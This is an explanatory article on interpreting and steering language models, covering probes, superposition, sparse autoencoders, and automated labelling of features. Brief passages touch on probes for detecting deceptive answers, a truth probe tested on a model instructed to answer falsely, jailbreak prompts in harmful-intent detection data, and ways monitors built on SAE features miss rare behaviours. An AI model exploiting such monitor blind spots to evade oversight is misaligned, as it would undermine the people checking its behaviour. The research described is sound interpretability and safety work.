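# Scalable methods for controlling and interpreting large language models

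## What is being read and changed inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and estimates which piece of text comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Engineers choose the training procedure but not what the model learns from it. Training sets the values of billions of numbers, called weights, and nobody can tell what a weight does by looking at it. While the model runs, it uses the weights to turn each piece of incoming text into long lists of other numbers, from which it produces the reply. Interpretability is the study of what these internal numbers represent. Steering means changing them while the model runs in order to change the reply.

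Most control of language models is done by prompting or fine-tuning, without directly reading or changing the model's activations. In prompting, a user or developer puts instructions in ordinary language before the question. In fine-tuning, a developer changes the model's weights by continuing its training on examples of the desired behaviour. Neither method requires a theory of what happens inside the model. To be worth using, a technique that works on activations must either do something that a good prompt or a short round of fine-tuning does badly, or give an investigator information that is missing from the model's visible output.

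### From a token to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that processes text in a stack of similar layers. A fixed program first cuts a prompt, such as "The capital of France is", into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model then looks up each token's embedding, which is a vector, or ordered list of numbers. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) uses Pythia-410M in its experiments, a small open model whose vectors each hold 1,024 numbers. Vectors in larger models usually hold several thousand.

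The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. Pythia-410M has 24 layers. A layer contains two kinds of block. The attention block moves information between positions: it computes a weighted sum over the tokens so far, so the vector at "is" can take in something from the vector at "France". The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, handles each position separately, transforming what is already in the vector and often supplying stored facts. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes an update of the same length and adds it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the standard layer this way, where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$:

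$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The formula omits normalisation, a rescaling step that real models apply. Over all layers, the formula gives a final vector equal to the embedding plus the sum of every block's update. This additive structure, which Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) made central to the subject, makes transformers comparatively easy to analyse. Researchers can examine how much each block contributed, and whatever an early layer adds remains available to later layers unless a later update cancels it.

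After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix, which yields a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, "Paris", "Lyon" and "the", with scores 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. The program running the model picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process for the next one.

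### Activations, directions and probes

An activation is the vector of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token. A 1,000-token prompt produces about 25 million of these numbers in Pythia-410M's residual stream alone (24 layers × 1,024 numbers × 1,000 tokens). That is too many to inspect one by one, so researchers look for directions in activation space instead.

A direction is a vector with as many numbers as the activation, and it stands for some concept or behaviour. The dot product measures how far an activation lies along the direction by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products. When the direction has length one, this is also called the projection. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a "furriness" direction, where a large projection means that, at that layer, the model represents the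 input as strongly involving furriness.

The linear representation hypothesis is the proposal that concepts behave like this in general. Each has a direction $\phi_i$, and an activation is approximately a sum of directions, each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present:

$$h \approx \alpha_1\phi_1 + \alpha_2\phi_2 + \alpha_3\phi_3 + \dots$$

The idea that models store concepts along directions first became attractive because of an old observation about word embeddings. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen". The way networks compute is another reason to expect this. Most of their arithmetic is multiplication and addition, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that the next layer can pick out a concept stored along a direction in a single step,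 whereas a concept stored in a more complicated format would take several.

Barez and colleagues separate a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every concept is best represented by a direction, from a weak version, in which only some are. The strong version looks false. Days of the week and months of the year form circles in some models, and Yao, Li and Liu (2026) note in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that no single direction can capture them. Directions may also change during a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that information a model represents as factual at the start can be on the non-factual side by the end, though generic information mostly stays where it was. Only the weak version is worth relying on, and a direction found in one kind of text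 still needs to be checked in another.

Researchers usually test whether an activation contains some piece of information by training a probe, a simple and usually linear classifier that detects a property from activations. To build one for "this text is in French", a researcher collects labelled passages, records an activation $h$ for each at some layer, and fits a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ is high for French and low for everything else. High accuracy on new passages shows that the property can be decoded from the activations. A flexible enough classifier can memorise its training examples, so Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, recommends comparing probes with controls. One control is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract that accuracy from the accuracy with the real labels.

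Unlike probing, editing changes the model's computation. The researcher replaces the activation $h$ with, for example, $h + \alpha v$, and the remaining layers run on the altered activation. The added direction $v$ is called a steering vector, and $\alpha$ sets its strength.

The best vector for reading a concept from a model's activations can differ from the best vector for adding that concept. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows this with two concepts, "cat" and "happy", and made-up numbers can illustrate it. Suppose a model stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). A text with cat at strength 2 and happy at strength 1 gives the activation (2.6, 0.8). Projecting this onto the cat direction returns 2.6 instead of 2, because the two directions overlap. The vector (1, −0.75) is the right probe because it is perpendicular to "happy"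 and returns exactly 2. But adding that probe vector to the activation raises cat by 1.56 and lowers happy by 0.94, while adding (1, 0) raises cat by 1 and leaves happy unchanged. The two vectors are easy to confuse because both are lists of two numbers, and software will accept either in either role. Yao and colleagues make the general point that vectors for reading and vectors for adding must change by different rules when all the activations are re-expressed in new coordinates.

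### More concepts than dimensions

A space of 1,024 dimensions can have at most 1,024 directions at right angles to one another, but a model that writes about law, chemistry and football surely needs more concepts than that. Superposition is the hypothesis that models store more concepts than they have dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

The smallest interesting case has three concepts in two dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) places them at 120° to each other: A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). A concept is read back by projecting the activation onto its direction and setting any negative result to zero.

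| Concepts present | Activation | Projections onto A, B, C | After setting negatives to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one concept is present, the readout recovers it perfectly. When two are present, it recovers the right pair at half strength. When all three are present, their directions cancel and the activation is the same as for an empty input, so no method could recover them. The scheme therefore works only when concepts are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. Most concepts in language are sparse, since a given concept, such as football, is absent from a typical sentence.

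Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can learn such arrangements. They trained a toy network to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two opposing pairs. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

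Real models have thousands of dimensions, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions that can fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Garg and colleagues calculated how wide a layer must be to store $m$ features when at most $k$ are present at once. A width proportional to $k^2 \log m$ is enough for linear probes to recover every feature to within a fixed error, and a much narrower layer would not work. This width only doubles when $m$ grows from a million to a trillion, but it quadruples when $k$ doubles. If nonlinear decoding is allowed, a width proportional to $k \log(m/k)$ is enough.

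Superposition is one reason single neurons are hard to interpret. A neuron here is one entry in the list, or one axis of the space. In the example above, the first neuron goes to 1 for concept A and to −0.5 for both B and C, so a reading of −0.5 could mean either B or C. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Rotation can also make neurons polysemantic. Shi and colleagues take two concepts stored at right angles, one per neuron, and rotate the whole arrangement by 45°. Each neuron then responds to both concepts, although the concepts still don't overlap and no information is lost. Rotating the residual stream like this doesn't change what the model can compute, provided the weights are rotated to match, so there is little reason to expect its individual axes to mean anything. There is more reason to expect individual neurons inside an MLP to be meaningful, because the MLP applies a nonlinear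 function to each one separately, but researchers find polysemantic neurons there too.

Superposition remains a hypothesis for full-sized language models, as Barez and colleagues stress, and mixed neurons alone do not prove it. Either way, the units to look for are directions, and the axes do not show where those directions lie. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, are the best-known attempt to find them.

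### Why decodable does not mean used

Probes can recover a lot of information from the residual stream, including sentence structure, facts and whether a statement is true, and the next-token prediction doesn't reveal much of it, as *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes. A successful probe doesn't establish whether the model uses the information. Belinkov attributes this to how probes are made. A probe is fitted only after the model has been trained and frozen, and it has no connection to the model's own output. An activation can contain information that no later layer uses.

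Jiang gives an example with two numbers. Suppose the model writes the same yes-or-no fact $y$ twice, so that $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads the first copy while later layers use only the second. Deleting the first copy disables the probe but doesn't change the model's behaviour, so a careless experimenter would conclude that the model doesn't use $y$ at all. Jiang found similar redundancy in tests on small sequence models. After deleting the probe's direction, Jiang fitted a fresh probe to what was left, and its accuracy was within 0.02 of the original in 58 of 60 runs.

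In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in a larger model, Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They studied a truth probe while the model was under instruction to answer factual questions falsely. They broke the model's activations into features and ranked them by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. Only 2 of the top 16 features appeared on both lists. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both measures changed the answer on 13% of statements, compared with 6% for 16 features that ranked high for the probe alone and 1% for a random set. Features that aligned with the probe therefore had some effect on the answer, but alignment was a poor guide to which features drove it.

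*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the opposite mismatch in image models that count objects, where middle-layer activations influence the answer although a linear probe can barely extract the count from them. A linear probe can also fail because the information requires a nonlinear decoder, so a failed probe is weak evidence that the information is absent. Shi and colleagues store two rare concepts as opposite ends of a single number. No linear probe can account for more than half the variation in either concept, but if each is present 5% of the time, a simple nonlinear decoder accounts for about 95%.

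Evidence that a model uses a representation requires changing the representation, running the rest of the model, and checking whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Some purposes don't need this evidence. Detecting deceptive answers, for example, requires only a signal that reliably accompanies deception. Barez and colleagues accept probes for detection and triage, but not as proof of how a model works.

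### Three meanings of scale

Researchers describe many of these methods as scalable, and the word covers three separate demands.

One sense of scaling concerns the number of components to explain. Early interpretability researchers inspected neurons by hand, but sparse autoencoders have since produced millions of features from a single model. At five minutes each, a million features would take one person about 42 working years to describe, so scaling in this sense means automating that routine work.

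*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compares 17 models ranging from 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers set by training. A method could automatically label every feature of the smallest model and still fail on the largest, because the representations differ or the method requires too much computation.

The volume of text to monitor is also a difficulty, because a deployed model produces new activations at every layer for every token it processes. A linear probe adds only one dot product per token, but asking a second language model to describe each activation in words takes far more computation. Barez and colleagues note that most methods for tracing a model's internal computation explain the choice of one particular token, while the behaviour an overseer cares about may unfold over thousands.

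## Splitting activations into features with sparse autoencoders

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on millions or billions of activations from one place in a language model. The SAE learns a dictionary of directions and reconstructs each activation as accurately as it can by combining only a few of them. If the model stores concepts as overlapping directions and uses only a few at a time, the dictionary should contain directions close to those.

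### One activation, step by step

The encoder turns an activation $x$ of $n$ numbers into $M$ feature strengths, where $M$ is usually much larger than $n$. The decoder turns the strengths back into an activation, $\hat{x}$. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper for a set of SAEs from Google DeepMind, write the two halves as

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

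Each row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ reads the strength of one feature, and each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction that feature adds. In the simplest design $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained such an SAE to minimise a loss of this form:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)|$$

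The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of all feature strengths multiplied by $\lambda$. Without the penalty, a dictionary with more features than dimensions could reconstruct every activation by combining hundreds of features, none of which would have to correspond to a concept.

Take the activation (2.6, 0.8) from the earlier example, which holds "cat" at strength 2 and "happy" at strength 1. Suppose a trained SAE has four features, with these made-up weights and a decoder bias of zero:

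| Feature | Encoder row | Encoder bias | Raw score | After ReLU | After TopK, k = 2 | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, −0.75) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | (1, 0) |
| happy | (0, 1.25) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| football | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0 | −1.6 | 0 | 0 | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| law | (0.8, −0.6) | −1.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | (0.8, −0.6) |

With ReLU, the decoder adds 2 × (1, 0), 1 × (0.6, 0.8) and 0.1 × (0.8, −0.6), which gives (2.68, 0.74). The squared error is 0.01. The strengths sum to 3.1, so at λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.31 and the loss is 0.32. Further training would push the stray "law" reading to zero. But once the reconstruction is exact, lowering "cat" from 2 to 1.95 adds 0.0025 to the error and reduces the penalty by 0.005, so the L1 penalty makes an SAE understate the strength of features that are present.

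The TopK design avoids this by dropping the penalty. It keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. In the example, this removes "law" and rebuilds the activation exactly. A third design, JumpReLU, learns a threshold for each feature. It sets strengths below the threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. Its penalty depends on the number of active features, called L0, and not on their strength.

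### What a dictionary costs

A dictionary of one million features for a 4,096-number activation needs 4,096 × 1,000,000 weights in the encoder and the same number in the decoder, or about 8.2 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with activations of this length, has about 8 billion parameters, so the dictionary for one of its 32 layers is about as large as the model. Dictionaries for all 32 layers would need about 262 billion parameters.

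Running the SAE takes far more computation in the encoder than in the decoder. The encoder has to score all million features for each token, which takes about 4.1 billion multiplications, while the decoder uses only the few active features. Storing a billion activations of this length for training takes about 8 terabytes at two bytes per number.

### From a one-layer model to GPT-4

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied a one-layer transformer whose MLP had 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The team trained SAEs on 8 billion of the MLP's activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and focused on one with 4,096. Many of its features had a single recognisable subject, such as Arabic text. More training data made the features look sharper. Some features stopped firing during training, and the team periodically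 reset these "dead" features so that they could learn something else. They took no position on whether a model is really made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI applied sparse autoencoders to commercial models. Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet and used it to make a chatbot that worked the bridge into its answers, as Peng, Movva and colleagues describe in *Position* (2025). OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) used TopK to train a dictionary of 16 million features, few of them dead, on GPT-4's residual stream activations from 40 billion tokens.

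OpenAI's team also measured how error falls as dictionaries grow. The survey *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) reports that reconstruction error follows a power law in the number of features and in $k$, provided $k$ is small compared with the length of the activation. Under a power law, each doubling of the dictionary cuts the error by about the same percentage. Error also follows a power law in training compute. Larger language models need more features to reach the same error at the same $k$, so the compute needed grows faster than the length of the activation alone would suggest.

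Low reconstruction error is only a proxy for useful features. OpenAI's larger SAEs generally did better on its own quality measures. But SAEBench, a later benchmark that scores SAEs on tasks such as detecting concepts, found that a better trade-off between sparsity and error did not reliably improve the other scores.

### Dictionaries available now

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, is the most thorough public set of SAEs. It covers the attention output, MLP output and residual stream at every layer of Gemma 3, a family of open models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The SAEs have about 16,000 to one million features, with targets of 10 to 150 active at a time. *Gemma Scope 2 4B IT*, Google's guide to the SAEs for one of the models, suggests 64,000 or 256,000 features with 30 to 60 active for most purposes. McDougall and colleagues made versions for the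 chat models by continuing to train the SAEs on Gemma's own replies to user prompts. According to the release announcement, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters.

Fewer SAEs are available for larger models. Goodfire, an interpretability company, released an SAE for Llama 3.3 70B in January 2025, and in 2026 the Qwen Scope project released SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models. Researchers have also published transcoders, a variant that predicts an MLP's output from its input, for Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3.

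An SAE that works token by token, with 64 active features per token, yields 32,000 feature activations for a 500-token reply, many of them about syntax or particular words. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026), Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson instead averaged the residual stream over a whole turn of conversation and trained an SAE on the averages, which would yield only 64 activations for the same reply. They tested this on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. When the model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, the strongest per-token features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

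Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared both kinds of feature and preferred the turn-averaged ones as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. Asked to pick the right turn out of ten from the features alone, it succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% of the time with per-token ones, which often contain distinctive words. Averaging is useful for studying how a model behaved, but it loses detail about what the model wrote.

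### Google DeepMind's comparison with linear probes

If SAE features match the concepts a model uses, a detector built from a few of them should not rely on accidental patterns in its training data and should still work on unfamiliar text. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this prediction by trying to detect harmful intent in prompts, using layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Their 4,046 training examples mixed harmful requests with harmless instructions and included several jailbreaks, which are texts designed to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. Another 3,850 examples came from other datasets and used different jailbreaks. Some of these paired harmful-looking text with a harmless task, such as listing synonyms for its key words.

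AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe on the best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of the prediction. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

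*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE probes with ordinary probes on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks on Gemma-2-9B. It also tested harder versions of the tasks, with scarce examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. On average, SAE probes did worse than ordinary ones in every condition. The team's follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, reports that promising SAE results repeatedly disappeared once they built a strong enough baseline. AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, also found that SAEs did worse than simpler baselines.

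In response, Smith and colleagues gave basic SAE research a lower priority, though they kept SAEs as a tool and their team released Gemma Scope 2 later that year. They did not claim to know why the SAE probes did worse. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would fail this test. Two known defects of current dictionaries could also explain the result.

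### Missing and absorbed concepts

A dictionary can lack the concept an investigator needs. Smith and colleagues checked for this by training a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation. AUROC fell by 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the SAE had discarded information the probe needed. McDougall and colleagues note that narrow dictionaries entirely miss some features that wider ones capture, and that measuring how much a dictionary misses is still an open problem. Gaps can be expected because training minimises average error. A concept that appears once in ten million tokens adds almost nothing to that average, so using a feature for a common concept reduces the loss more. This is a problem for safety work because the most concerning behaviours may be rare.

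Feature absorption is a different defect, in which the dictionary has the right feature but it fails to fire on some examples where it should. Suppose a model represents the word "snake" as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length one, for "starts with S" and for the animal. A dictionary with one feature for each direction needs both to be active, with a total strength of 2. If the "snake" feature instead points halfway between the two directions, it can rebuild the same activation alone, at strength 1.41. Training for sparsity favors the second arrangement. The "starts with S" feature then fires on "sun" and "sofa" but not on "snake". A person who read its top examples would see nothing wrong, but a monitor that relied on it would miss every occurrence of "snake".

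Matryoshka SAEs are the main attempt to fix absorption. They are trained to reconstruct the activation using only the first features in the dictionary, then using a larger group that includes them, and so on. A general feature early in the list therefore cannot depend on a specialised later one to cover its exceptions. Smith and colleagues thought the method had made substantial progress on absorption, and Gemma Scope 2 uses a version of it.

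### Random weights and random seeds

Researchers usually judge a feature by asking a language model to describe the texts on which it fires, then testing how well the description predicts new cases. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that such tests do not separate trained transformers from a control with random weights, which has learned nothing about language. Even in a random network, the same word always starts from the same embedding, so an SAE can find a feature for "Tuesday" that the describing model labels perfectly. A good description therefore shows that the text has regularities and that the SAE has picked them up, but it is weak evidence about what the transformer has learned.

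Another control is to train the SAE twice. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, keeping the model and data the same and changing only the random starting weights. For a dictionary of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features appeared in both runs. TopK SAEs were less stable than ReLU SAEs with the L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations but should not be read as the list of features the model uses.

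### Massive activations

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the features that matter most to a model are less likely than others to reappear from one SAE training run to the next. They trained TopK SAEs on ten open models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and ranked each feature by how much the model's predictions worsened when they set it to zero. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random.

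The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries of a transformer's activation vectors at a few tokens, often the first. Because of them, a single direction, the first principal component (PC1), accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variation in activations at the middle layers. An SAE must rebuild this component, and TopK lets it do so in many equally good ways. Suppose the component is (100, 0). One feature pointing along (1, 0) can supply it at strength 100. So can two features pointing along (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87), each at strength 100, because their second entries cancel. Different training runs produce different sets of such features. If an experimenter deletes the second feature of this pair, the activation becomes roughly (50, 87), and the uncancelled 87 damages the model. The feature therefore looks vital although it has no meaning of its own.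 In four models, the uncancelled part alone reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage.

The same component also flatters the standard measure of accuracy. If PC1 holds a share $w_1$ of the variation and the SAE rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

$$\frac{\text{unexplained share outside PC1}}{\text{unexplained share overall}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w_1}$$

On Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the variation overall, yet left 33% of the variation outside PC1 unexplained.

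Two changes to training fixed most of the ranking problem. The first, an L1 penalty, favours the single aligned feature because its total strength is 100, while the pair's is 200. On GPT-2, adding the penalty raised the share of top-50 features that reappeared from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or error. Delisle and Tan prefer the second change, which subtracts the PC1 part of the activation before passing it to the SAE and adds it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the top-50 share from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. It also cut the error outside PC1 by about a third on Qwen-2.5-7B, though about 22% remained unexplained.

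The damage to existing dictionaries varies. For the first Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, the error outside PC1 was within about 5% of the overall figure, partly because some developers rescale activations first. It was about double the overall figure for Gemma Scope 2 and nearly 100 times for Qwen Scope. The Qwen Scope ratio fell to about 1.03 once Delisle and Tan excluded extreme activations, as Qwen Scope's developers had done in training. Massive activations explain why top-ranked features were so unreliable, but they don't explain the wider instability that Paulo and Belrose reported, since even after the repair only 44% to 68% of features across the whole dictionary reappeared in a second run.

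### Finding concepts nobody specified

Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but argue that they come from the wrong kind of task. In detection and steering, the researcher already knows the concept and can target it directly with a labelled dataset or a plain prompt. They expect SAEs to do better when the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for. In their main example, a team that overlaps with theirs trained an SAE on numerical representations of news headlines, kept the features that predicted how many readers engaged, and had a language model label them. The labels became hypotheses, such as that headlines about a certain subject attract more readers. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or prompting a language model directly, and human raters found them more helpful.

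Imperfect features also do less harm here. A feature that fires on only half its cases would be a bad detector, but a researcher can still get the right idea from it and then check that idea on the texts without the SAE. This check protects against false leads but not against missing concepts that the dictionary lacks, since no feature would lead anyone to look for them.

It is less clear whether SAEs are better at discovery than simpler tools. An SAE feature for question marks showed Smith and colleagues that only their harmless examples contained questions, a flaw that would have misled any probe. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in datasets by using simple methods, such as reading the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe.

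*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test. It compares two methods for finding differences between two models, using their replies to 1,000 real user prompts. One method passed the replies through a separate "reader" model with an SAE and looked for features that fired more often for one of the two models. The other had a language model list the differences in each pair of replies and then grouped and summarised the lists. On 500 new prompts, the two methods' hypotheses were about equally accurate and interesting, but the SAE's were more literal. For example, in a comparison of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language-model method found that one used more tables, while the SAE method found more pipe and hyphen characters. Only the language-model method found that a version of Qwen trained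 on risky financial advice wrote far shorter replies, averaging 68 tokens against 496.

This weakens the claim that discovery needs an SAE, at least when the evidence is in the text. Concepts that a model represents but rarely expresses are harder to find. Kempf and colleagues tested one such case, a Gemma model trained to assume its user was female, and neither method found the assumption. It almost never showed in the model's replies, and the SAE was applied only to a different model's activations on those replies. Kempf and colleagues think that access to Gemma's own activations could plausibly have exposed the assumption. Auditing games test this kind of claim.

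## Using language models to label features and score the labels

A trained SAE gives each feature a direction but no label, and researchers leave most of the labeling to other language models. They first run the model under study on a large sample of text and record where each feature fires. A second language model, the explainer, reads some of the passages where a feature fired and writes a short label for it, such as "references to the 1980s". A scorer, usually also a language model, reads the label and some new passages and predicts where the feature fires in them. The score measures how well these predictions match the recorded activations. The label is the scorer's only information about the feature, so a good score suggests that the label is informative.

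### Simulation scoring on GPT-2

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, built this pipeline at OpenAI before SAEs were common. They labelled all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and used GPT-4 as both explainer and scorer. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the procedure. The team ran GPT-2 on 50,000 passages and showed GPT-4 the 20 that activated a given neuron most strongly. GPT-4 wrote a label, then used it to simulate the neuron by predicting an activation for every token of a passage. The score is the correlation between the simulated activations $s$ and the real ones $a$:

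$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(s, a)}{\sigma_s\,\sigma_a}$$

A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that the simulation is no help.

OpenAI reported that only about 0.3% of neurons, just over 1,000, had labels that scored at least 0.8, and described most of those neurons as not very interesting. Scores were lower in deeper layers and in larger models. In layer 10 the average was 0.147, even on a test set that included the passages with the strongest activations. The team then searched the same layer for directions that GPT-4 could explain, adjusting each direction to raise its score, and the average rose to 0.718. This suggested that single neurons were the wrong thing to label, although a search that optimises a score will naturally find high ones.

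The team used correlation as a substitute for ablation scoring, which it trusted more but which takes more computation. In ablation scoring, the experimenter replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measures how much GPT-2's predictions change. The score is 1 if they don't change at all and 0 if the simulation is no better than replacing every activation with the neuron's average. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked the published labels more strictly. They tested whether a neuron fires on all the texts that match its label and on no others, and whether changing the neuron changes how the model handles the labelled concept. Even GPT-4's highest-confidence labels had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind the labels implied.

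Simulation also makes the score depend on a second model that nobody fully understands. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), a survey of labelling methods, points out that a high score may reflect the simulator's skill at guessing patterns rather than the quality of the label.

### Cheaper scores

Simulation was too expensive for dictionaries with millions of features. In July 2024, the research group EleutherAI estimated that earlier methods would cost about $200,000 for 1.5 million GPT-2 features. Its own pipeline would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

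Detection and fuzzing save compute mostly by giving the scorer an easier task. In detection, the scorer reads a passage and answers yes or no to whether the feature fires anywhere in it. In fuzzing, the scorer reads a passage with certain tokens marked and judges whether the feature fires on them. A label that names the right word but the wrong context can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection, so the two work best together. Embedding scores take even less compute. A small model turns the label and each passage into vectors, and a good label should be closer to passages where the feature fires than to other passages.

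Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, give these costs for scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each:

| Score | Llama 70B as scorer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, one token at a time | $18,700 | $219,100 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
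| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Embedding (small separate model) | $50 | $50 |

All-at-once simulation needs the scorer's probabilities for the tokens of its own prompt, which companies that sell access to leading closed models don't provide. Writing labels with Llama 3.1 70B costs about $200 per million features. On these figures, checking a label by detection costs about 30 times as much as writing it.

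Fuzzing and detection scores agree with human ratings about as well as simulation scores do, but embedding scores agree much less. Human raters judged how well 81 labels fitted the passages, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation, 0.59 with detection and 0.32 with embedding scores.

The choice of passages affects the label. An explainer that sees only the passages with the strongest activations tends to write a precise label that misses the feature's weaker activations. Passages sampled from the whole range produce labels that cover more cases but are sometimes too vague. Paulo and colleagues used 40 passages of 32 tokens, so they expected to miss features that depend on longer stretches of text. Some features provide few or no passages to label. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, about 30% activated fewer than 200 times in 10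 million tokens, and 15% never activated.

### Rare features and false alarms

Recall and precision measure how well a label picks out a feature's firings. Recall is the share of firings that the label catches, and precision is the share of tokens flagged by the label on which the feature fires. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word *stop*" has high recall and low precision, while "*stop* after *don't*" has high precision but misses the firings after "won't".

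Simulation scoring can miss the first mistake. For example, the feature might have activations of 0, 0, 8, 0 on the passage "Please don't stop now", counting each word as one token. A simulator using the broad label predicts 0, 0, 10, 0, so the correlation is 1. The error appears only if the test also includes a passage such as "They stop here", where the feature is inactive but the simulator predicts 0, 10, 0. The correlation over both passages is 0.65. Researchers have often scored labels mainly on passages where the feature is active.

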